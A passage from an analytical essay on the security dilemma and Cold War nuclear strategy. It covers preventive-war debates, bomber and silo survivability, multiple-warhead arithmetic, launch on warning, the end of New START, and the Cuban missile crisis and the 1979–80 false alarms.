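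Submarines make it easier to distinguish preparing to strike first from preparing to retaliate, because one side's submarine-launched missiles are little use against the other side's submarines. Hunting submarines takes sonar, aircraft and other special equipment. A government that wants only to retaliate can do without this equipment, and not buying it is some evidence that the government doesn't plan to strike first. If the equipment worked well, however, a peaceful government would be tempted to buy it for protection, and might assume that a rival who knew it was peaceful would not mind. Jervis thought this situation unlikely.

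If nobody can find the submarines, both sides can build as many as they like without endangering each other. Jervis believed that Europe could have been equally stable in the first decade of the twentieth century, had its leaders understood the power of the defence. Nuclear stability of this kind requires both sides to see nuclear weapons as useful only for all-out retaliation. If they come to believe that limited nuclear strikes could be useful, the forces they want for protection are again the forces they would want for coercion, and submarines lose most of their power to reassure.

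### Is the rival frightened or greedy?

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two theories of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, each side mainly wants to be safe, but each side's threats make the other more frightened and more heavily armed, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness that lets it demand more, so the remedy is to show strength. The usual example of the spiral model is the outbreak of war in 1914, and the usual example of the deterrence model is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

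The two theories give opposite advice because they assume different types of rival. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) applies this distinction to China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard prescription is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages and communicate its resolve, but if they are insecure, the same measures may make them more dangerous.

A rival's reaction to an arms build-up is poor evidence of whether it is aggressive or frightened, since both kinds of state respond by arming. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be either. A builds more weapons, and so does B. If 90 per cent of aggressive states and 80 per cent of frightened ones would have done this, A should raise its estimate of the chance that B is aggressive only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

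Governments tend to read far too much into other states' alarm at their actions because they assume that only a state with hostile plans would fear them. At Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved that the Soviet Union had hostile plans. American opinion later softened, and Jervis cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36 per cent of military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

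Knowing about the security dilemma can lead a government to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders in the 1930s believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and this made them readier to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis's second variable is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, and when they can, this partly eases the problem. A government that can buy purely defensive weapons can resist an aggressor without alarming a frightened neighbour, so it does not have to guess which one it faces.

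### Does the dilemma cause wars?

Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that the security dilemma explains much less than its proponents think. In his view, states that want only security, and know this about each other, have nothing to fear. If one of them is known to be greedy, the others are right to arm, so their arming is not a tragic mistake. He concluded that wars need a real aggressor. This is a fair criticism of histories that treat every war as a misunderstanding. It is less reassuring for a state that has just met a stranger, because the mere possibility that the stranger is an aggressor makes fear reasonable.

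Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) argued that states which want only security can usually identify each other. A government reveals a good deal about itself through its public debates and its treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours. It can also make gestures of restraint that a greedy state would give up too much by imitating. If Kydd is right, long rivalries between peaceful states should be rare, and a state that still looks dangerous after years of scrutiny probably is dangerous.

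*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that a state acting to show its peaceful motives will often make itself more vulnerable if the other side turns out to be an aggressor. This risk would be greatest where attack has the advantage, which is also where reassurance is most needed.

Even Jervis came to doubt the theory's most obvious application, the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls reading one of Jervis's later articles three or four times before realising it denied that the security dilemma had caused the conflict.

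In *War and International Politics*, John Mearsheimer (2025) argues that states have difficulty discerning each other's intentions with confidence, especially future intentions. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, but within five years Japan was its friend and China its enemy. He adds that even a small chance of destruction is enough to keep a government worried.

Kydd's evidence cannot fully answer this, since a neighbour's peaceful record is weak evidence of how a future government will behave. But Mearsheimer's argument seems to predict more fear than we see. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and either could elect a hostile government, yet neither arms against the other. A defender of Mearsheimer could reply that they have had a common enemy and American protection. That is probably part of the explanation, but it also means that uncertainty about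 the future does not by itself determine how much two states fear each other now.

*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026), the most recent challenge to Jervis, compares his approach with a theory in which great powers can never escape the dilemma. Rosato reviews the behaviour of great powers from 1871 to 1990 and concludes that the dilemma almost always led them to compete for the means to security, and that offence-defence theory explains the record less well. This counts against the hope that the right weapons could end competition. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's claim that the dilemma varies in severity, because Rosato allows that great powers compete "more or less intensely", and a competition between two submarine fleets need not lead to war.

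### Can anyone measure the balance?

The theory also needs a way to tell, before a war, whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis admitted that there was no simple method. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage, but later studies cast doubt on this. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga had dismissed the attempt to classify weapons at the disarmament talks between the world wars, saying that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to such critics that the lack of an exact line did not make every case doubtful.

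Some disputes arise because whether a weapon serves defence or attack depends on what other weapons its owner has. Booth and Wheeler give the example of the missile defences that the George W. Bush administration justified as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that these defences could support a disarming nuclear strike by stopping the few enemy missiles that survived it.

Despite these problems, the balance may help to explain when wars happen. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, examined Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789, and concluded that war is more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models how the balance affects the welfare of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons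 are enough to deter attack. As the advantage moves towards attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. If the model is right, a small improvement in defence could leave both states worse off when attack starts with a very large advantage.

### What could an observer learn from light years away?

To apply Jervis's theory to a pair of rivals, an analyst needs to know the distance and barriers between them, what their weapons can do, how much warning each would have, and how much damage each could survive. The analyst also needs to know what each side believes about these facts, how much risk it will tolerate, and whether it wants more than safety.

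Distance is the easiest of these to learn from afar, since astronomers can measure how far away a star is. On Earth, distance usually helps the defender because it gives time to prepare and exposes the attacker on the way. Projectiles like those in *The Killing Star* would remove most of that benefit. An observer could still calculate the longest possible warning from the distance and an assumed speed, without knowing anything about the neighbour's politics.

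Technology would be harder to judge. A telescope might pick up radio signals, industrial gases in an atmosphere or the waste heat of a very large energy supply. These would give a rough, out-of-date idea of a civilisation's capacity, but would not show whether it had hidden weapons, or settlements elsewhere that could retaliate if its home planet were destroyed. They also would not reliably distinguish defence from offence, because an engine that could drive a ship between stars could also drive a weapon.

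An astronomer who detected an artificial heat source would have almost none of the evidence that Kydd relies on. A government on Earth can read its rival's newspapers, follow its elections and watch how it treats a small country next door. The astronomer could do none of this, and might not know whether the source belonged to one society or to several that were afraid of each other. The astronomer might learn enough to estimate whether an attack was possible, but would have very little evidence of whether its builders were greedy, frightened or aware that anyone was watching.

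## How did fear of a first strike shape Cold War nuclear forces?

Some American officials in the late 1940s wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear force, even though they knew far more about it than an astronomer could learn about a distant civilisation. The United States had an embassy in Moscow, and the two countries had just fought a war on the same side.

### The case for preventive war

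Only the United States had atomic bombs until the first Soviet test in August 1949. American planners in those years expected the next war to be total. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), they meant to win it with an early atomic attack on Soviet industry, and regarded any deterrent effect as a bonus. They also believed that most bombers would get through any defences. If so, the surest way to protect American cities was to destroy enemy bombers before they took off.

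General Orvil Anderson turned this belief into a doctrine. As the main author of an official report on the air war against Japan, he argued that a country commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. Attacking that force first would therefore count as defence. A Soviet general could have applied the same definition to the American bomber fleet.

A board of scientists and officers that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion in December 1947. It wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that American forces could attack before an enemy seriously damaged them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change. Truman was not persuaded, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

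After the Soviet test, the argument for preventive war was that the United States had limited time to act. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret 1950 review of American strategy, estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs and would have 200 by mid-1954. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for acting before then, which was that a couple of hundred bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry, so a larger American stockpile would no longer be much of an advantage. In August 1950 the secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

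*NSC 68* rejected preventive war mainly on the grounds that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. An earlier military study had estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might strengthen the public's will to fight. *NSC 68* also made a moral argument. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and many people elsewhere would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a tolerable peace afterwards.

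It is hard to tell how much the moral argument mattered. Truman held back when the Soviet Union had no bombs to retaliate with, but in 1947 the United States had only about a dozen. No American president of that period had to decide whether to use a weapon that could reliably eliminate the rival at no risk.

*NSC 68* allowed a pre-emptive attack in answer to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered", and called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, before that blow fell. It also warned that if an isolated United States ever came to favour a surprise attack, the Soviet Union would probably not wait for it. Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack eight years later.

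In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs briefed President Eisenhower on its plan for an early war. In August of the same year, he told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today" and asked how a war could be preventive if it left several cities in ruins, according to the transcript kept by the American Presidency Project. Korhonen gives a similar reason for the idea's defeat. After 1949, at least a few Soviet bombs would almost certainly have reached the United States, and losing even one city would have been a disaster. A later National Security Council report ruled out preventive war as unacceptable to both the United States and its main allies.

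### From counting bombers to counting survivors

If the United States was not going to attack first, it had to convince Soviet leaders that it could retaliate after a Soviet attack. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to study where to base its bombers. The Air Force planned to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions, by 1956. It would keep them at thirty bases in the United States in peacetime and send most of them to overseas bases if war began.

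Bombing missions were cheaper to fly from bases near the Soviet Union. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Using tanker aircraft to extend that distance to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. But bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers and would have little warning of their approach. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) concluded in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* that a Soviet attack would seriously damage most of the force on the ground.

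Bombers in the United States were safer only if they had time to leave. A few more hours of warning would have helped much more than buying more bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a single Soviet raid using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on American bases, but less than 20 per cent if there was adequate warning.

They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, landing them overseas only briefly to refuel, and evacuating them at the first sign of attack. Evacuation would start automatically when the radar network picked up enough unidentified aircraft. They suggested making the trigger sensitive enough to send the bombers away two or three times a year. They also wanted separate plans for evacuating the bombers and for sending them to attack, so that saving the force would come first.

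RAND's next report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), went further and warned that a large, unprotected bomber force could bring on an attack. A Soviet leader facing such a force would know that it could devastate his country, and that he could destroy the bombers on the ground. In the report's words, "He could win if and only if he struck first." RAND estimated that protecting the force would cost about five per cent of what the government already planned to spend on the force and its defences.

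Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the basing study, brought the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber, even in a strong shelter, would have about one chance in a million of surviving. Deterrence depended on the number of weapons that could still reach their targets after a first strike.

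In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that might be in shelters. If each of the last five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, only about a third of the weapons would destroy their targets, because the chances multiply.

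If two countries could each disarm the other, Wohlstetter argued, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, because each could survive only by shooting first. He opposed putting American Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe partly for this reason. The missiles would be too exposed to survive a Soviet attack but could destroy Soviet forces in a surprise attack, so Soviet leaders might take them as a sign that the United States planned to strike first.

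Many officers agreed with Wohlstetter that a deterrent is only as good as what would survive an attack, but they wanted a different remedy. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also called *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, accepted his premise and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming". But a force large enough to be overwhelming after a Soviet first strike would be even more powerful before one, giving the Soviet Union reason to fear an American first strike.

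Wohlstetter's logic has held up better than the estimates of Soviet strength he relied on. By late 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By his own test, the Soviet deterrent was the weaker one. White House officials studied a surprise attack on it during that year's Berlin crisis, but President Kennedy did not order one. A vulnerable force can therefore tempt an opponent to strike first without leading to war, at least when the opponent is unsure of destroying all of it.

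### Protection and its price

Wohlstetter warned that measures against a deliberate attack could make an accidental war more likely, especially keeping bombers in the air so that missiles could not destroy them on the ground. When he wrote, American bombers spent only about four per cent of their time flying. From 1961 to 1968, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock.

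Two of these flights ended in crashes that scattered plutonium, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion at Thule could have knocked out an American early-warning radar, and commanders expected a Soviet attack to start the same way. The Strategic Air Command ended the flights after the Thule crash.

Many more bombers waited on the ground. From 1961, crews kept about half of the force ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Commanders could launch them on a doubtful warning because, under a procedure called "fail-safe", a bomber turned back unless it received a specific order to continue. Suppose instead that 500 bombers took off with orders to attack unless recalled, and each had one chance in 10,000 of missing the recall. One false alarm would create about a five per cent chance that at least one bomber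 attacked the Soviet Union by mistake. Over twenty false alarms, the chance would rise to 63 per cent.

A missile cannot be recalled after launch, so planners protected missiles in other ways. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had already warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the planned bomber defences would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no notice. The United States began putting solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles in underground silos of steel and concrete in 1962, and had 1,000 of them by 1967. A warhead had to land very close to destroy a silo, so these missiles could survive an attack and did not have to be launched at the first alarm. But silos cannot move, so they became more vulnerable as Soviet missiles became more accurate.

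Missile submarines were much safer from attack because an attacker could not find them. The first American one went on patrol in 1960. Sending orders to the crew was difficult, since radio waves hardly penetrate seawater and an attack might destroy the transmitters on land. Throughout the Cold War, American submarine crews therefore had the physical ability to fire without a code from outside. Submarines also shortened the other side's warning. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach a bomber base or a capital in perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, compared with about thirty for a missile fired from the other superpower's territory. Submarines could thus make the other side more afraid of a surprise attack, even as they made their owner's retaliation more certain.

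### The arithmetic of multiple warheads

In 1970 the United States deployed the first missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, and its largest missile could carry ten warheads. Jervis's example involving such missiles assumed that two warheads always destroy a silo, but a more realistic version allows for misses and failures.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 800 silos on average. If each carries ten, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 200 missiles. A silo then survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attack destroys 960 silos on average.

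| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Missiles destroyed in their silos | 800 | 960 |
| Attacker's remaining missiles | 0 | 800 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | 8,000 |
| Victim's remaining missiles | 200 | 40 |
| Victim's remaining warheads | 200 | 400 |

With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up all its missiles and still faces 200 of the victim's. A smaller attack does not help, because each missile fired destroys an average of only 0.8 enemy missiles. With ten warheads per missile, each missile fired destroys an average of 4.8. The attacker also keeps 8,000 warheads in reserve and can threaten to use them on the victim's cities if the victim retaliates.

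Waiting also becomes more dangerous, because a side with 10,000 warheads that does not strike first may soon have only 400 left. Each side can work out that the other faces the same risk, which adds to the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

Still, the victim ends up with twice as many warheads in the second case (last line of the table). Four hundred warheads could destroy every large city in the attacker's country. A leader who cares mainly about those cities would have little reason to attack in either case, and submarines would add to the retaliation. Multiple warheads make a first strike more tempting only to leaders who think the balance of remaining forces matters, or who hope to stop or survive the retaliation.

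The calculation also assumes that warheads fail independently. If the 0.2 chance of failure came from a guidance fault common to all of them, sending a second warhead to each silo would not help, and the attacker would have a one-in-five chance of destroying no missiles. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a thousand silos, so a cautious leader would have trouble ruling out such a fault.

### Firing before the missiles land

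The victim could also upset the calculation by launching its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived. Under this policy, called launch on warning, a government fires when satellites and radars indicate an attack. In the example above, the attacker's 2,000 warheads would then hit empty silos. This option requires no new missiles or silos, and both superpowers kept it available.

Launch on warning also leaves very little time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, and detecting it, checking the warning and transmitting orders take up most of that time, so a leader might have ten minutes or less. Wohlstetter had expected governments to demand much clearer evidence before firing a missile than before sending up a bomber. Launch on warning requires them to act before an explosion can confirm the attack, and warning systems on both sides produced false alarms.

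A first strike might also kill the leader who was supposed to decide whether to retaliate. One remedy was to authorise others in advance. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes a policy from 1956 that left the president to determine "such authorization as may be given in advance". In 1957 Eisenhower approved secret authority for some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. An enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. To reduce the risk of unauthorised use, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* proposed locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command. The United States began fitting such locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s.

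The Soviet answer to the same problem was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, the leadership was to switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the General Staff in Moscow were lost, authority to retaliate would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version but kept the human crew.

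Yarynich believed that Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack was real, so he would have less reason to launch on warning. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the sensors and on the judgement of a few officers who would be cut off from everyone else. A nuclear accident during a communications failure could have looked to them like an attack that had destroyed the Soviet government.

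Soviet leaders also kept Perimeter secret. It could reassure them, but it could not deter an American attack on Moscow, because American leaders did not know that the Soviet Union could still retaliate afterwards. A second-strike capability deters only an opponent who knows or suspects that it exists.

### Why the superpowers limited their defences

Interceptors that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping a warhead. If its enemy attacks first with 10,000 warheads, at least 9,300 get through. If the country strikes first and leaves its enemy with the 400 warheads in the table, it can aim two or three interceptors at each, and only about 23 get through. Because the defence is far more useful to the side that strikes first, building one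 can look like preparation for a first strike.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to remove this threat. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Even if all 100 interceptors hit their targets, 300 of the 400 surviving warheads would get through. The treaty was also supposed to slow the arms race, because a country that expects to face a thousand interceptors has reason to build more warheads.

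The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did more for the first purpose than for the second. A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles. Satellite images showed how many silos each side had but not how many warheads each missile carried. The two governments had made it harder to defend against retaliation but were still free to build weapons that could destroy most of the other side's missiles in their silos.

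According to Milne (2017), rivals can either accept that each will remain vulnerable to the other and protect only their ability to retaliate, or look for ways to make a nuclear war tolerable. The 1972 treaty committed both governments to the first course on missile defence, but some officials in each kept hoping for the second. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection against smaller countries' missiles.

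### China's smaller force

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had only about twenty missiles that could reach the mainland United States. It normally stored their warheads separately, and the missiles took hours to fuel. China could not launch on warning or disarm either superpower.

This force would have done poorly on Wohlstetter's test, because an attacker with good information might have destroyed all of it. Chinese leaders relied instead on an attacker's doubt that it could find every missile. They hid missiles in caves and tunnels and later put some on trucks. If each of twenty missiles had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, there would still be an 88 per cent chance that at least one survived.

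Whether one surviving missile is enough to deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker's leaders would accept. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he thought its leaders might accept heavy losses again if not striking seemed even riskier. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. The Chinese experience fits Bundy's view better, since neither superpower attacked China. But it is weak evidence, because both superpowers had other reasons not to attack and neither had an overwhelming motive to do so.

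A small nuclear force kept off alert gives a rival little reason to fear a surprise attack, and it prevents a faulty radar from leading its owner to start a war within minutes. Neither benefit requires a treaty or inspections, but outsiders must be able to see that the force is small. This is harder when the missiles are hidden well enough to protect them.

China has since moved away from this model. It has built more than 300 new missile silos, and the US Defense Department reports that it is developing the ability to launch on warning. The Straight Arrow News article *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* gives an estimate that China's arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035. One plausible reason for the change is that better American sensors, accurate conventional weapons and missile defences have made it riskier to depend on a few weapons surviving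 a first strike.

### Alert forces and the end of New START

Much of the Cold War posture was still in place at the start of 2026. The United States had about 400 land-based missiles that could launch within minutes of an order, and several submarines on patrol, though its bombers had been off nuclear alert since 1991. Russia also kept missiles ready to fire. Under its published doctrine, one condition for using nuclear weapons is reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia. Both countries could therefore still launch on warning.

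The last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Kyiv Independent. It also provided for eighteen inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. *After New START* (2026) notes that the treaty's expiry left the two countries with no legally binding limits on these forces for the first time since the early 1970s.

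Verification had broken down earlier. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In a January 2025 report, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department could conclude only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired without an American reply.

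On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) said that month that no negotiations were under way, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking. Trump wanted China to join a new agreement. China refused because it had only a fraction as many warheads as either country, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026).

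Inspectors could never establish what a government intended. Wohlstetter wrote of aerial photography that no equipment "can disclose an intention from 40,000 feet". But inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads. At the start of 2026, American land-based missiles carried one warhead each, though some had room for three. Adding stored warheads to existing missiles is much quicker than building new ones, and is hard to see from space. In the example of 1,000 silos, an attacker with three warheads on each missile could destroy 960 of its rival's missiles by firing 667 of its own.

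## Did deterrence, communication or luck prevent nuclear war?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades with thousands ready to fire. Perhaps deterrence worked because leaders expected an attack to do them more harm than good. Perhaps talks, spying and inspections kept each side's fear of a first strike low enough to avoid war. Or perhaps a war could easily have started by accident and, by luck, did not. More than one of these explanations can be true, because the threat of retaliation may deter leaders from choosing war without preventing a computer from falsely reporting an attack.

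### Do nuclear weapons keep pairs of countries at peace?

Political scientists have tried to measure deterrence by comparing pairs of countries year by year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that when both countries in a pair had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the countries took more risks in minor disputes. Theorists call this combination the stability-instability paradox. If neither side expects a small clash to become a nuclear war, small clashes look safer to start. When only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons, the paper found that both disputes and wars became more likely.

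Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, checked Rauchhaus's work using his data and code. Taken literally, the original estimate meant that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) explain in a blog post that this figure came from a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely than others to go to war.

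Estimates in the millions often appear when one group in the data has no wars. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, finds the odds of war that best fit each group. For a group without wars, lower odds always fit better, however low they already are, so there is no best estimate. A program that does not detect this may report whatever extreme number it had reached when it stopped.

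How strongly the absence of war between nuclear powers supports deterrence depends on how likely those countries were to fight without nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1964. Counting each pair once for every year in which both had done so gives a rough total of 330 pair-years between 1949 and 1991, as the number of pairs grew from one to ten. None of those pairs fought a full-scale war, although Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other in border clashes in 1969. Suppose nuclear weapons made no difference. If such pairs fought on average once in every 500 pair-years, the chance of seeing no war over the period would be 52 per cent. If they fought once in every 100 pair-years, it would be less than 4 per cent.

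Nuclear-armed states had other reasons to stay at peace. Bell and Miller point out that a conventional war between great powers is also very destructive, and that most nuclear-armed states are far apart. India and Pakistan are neighbours, and in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. In many datasets, a conflict counts as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so whether Kargil qualifies depends on the death toll. There are so few cases that classifying this one differently can change a study's result.

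Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons make smaller conflicts more likely. Bell and Miller found little sign of this stability-instability paradox once they accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before acquiring nuclear weapons. They did find more low-level conflict when only one side was nuclear-armed, apparently because a country that acquires the bomb widens its interests and quarrels with new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* reanalysed the data and found that this effect was not robust, but that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as arming a rival's enemies. They found more indirect conflict when both states had nuclear weapons.

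Bell and Miller's result shows only that there are too few cases to measure deterrence's effect on war, not that deterrence fails. The better evidence for deterrence comes from what leaders did when they seriously considered an attack.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites, and some wanted to invade. The Air Force told Kennedy that it could expect to destroy only about 90 per cent of the known missiles. He chose a naval blockade instead. The United States had many times more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but one surviving missile in Cuba could still have destroyed an American city. Kennedy's choice is good evidence that a small chance of retaliation can deter a much stronger country.

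Kennedy's advisers believed that about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. American officials learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there. An invasion could have led to nuclear war, and the weapons could not deter one because the Americans did not know about them.

By the second week of the crisis, neither leader fully controlled events. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow. Another U-2, on a flight to the Arctic, strayed over Soviet territory. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The United States had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the explanation seems never to have reached the crew, who had lost contact with home. The submarine was carrying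 a nuclear torpedo. One officer later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of firing it. Some other Soviet submariners doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

The next morning, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence, learned the warning was false when no explosion followed.

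The crisis ended because Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid war and reached a bargain. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Deterrence gave them a reason to settle, and they were able to do so because they could communicate. But their agreement would have come too late if the captain of B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo.

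### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the bomber force's headquarters and the Pentagon showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States, according to UPI (2019). Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the false alarm to test software that had somehow fed a simulation into the live warning display. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, expected later changes to the system to prevent a repeat.

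Officers checked with the radar stations, which reported no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that there was some scepticism from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were calm.

In the best-known version of the story, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone of 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of his staff who heard it from Brzezinski, and some historians have since doubted it. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, certainly received a similar call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon rang Odom on 3 October 1979 about a submarine missile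 off Oregon. This was also a false alarm. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Real missile launches triggered some warnings. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the Soviet Union had launched missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, the previous night. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held an emergency conference call before deciding that it was not an attack.

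Less than three months later, on 3 June, a NORAD computer reported that submarines had launched 2 missiles, and then 200. All day, the computer sent out routine messages that gave the number of missiles as "000", but a faulty 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders took the alert no further.

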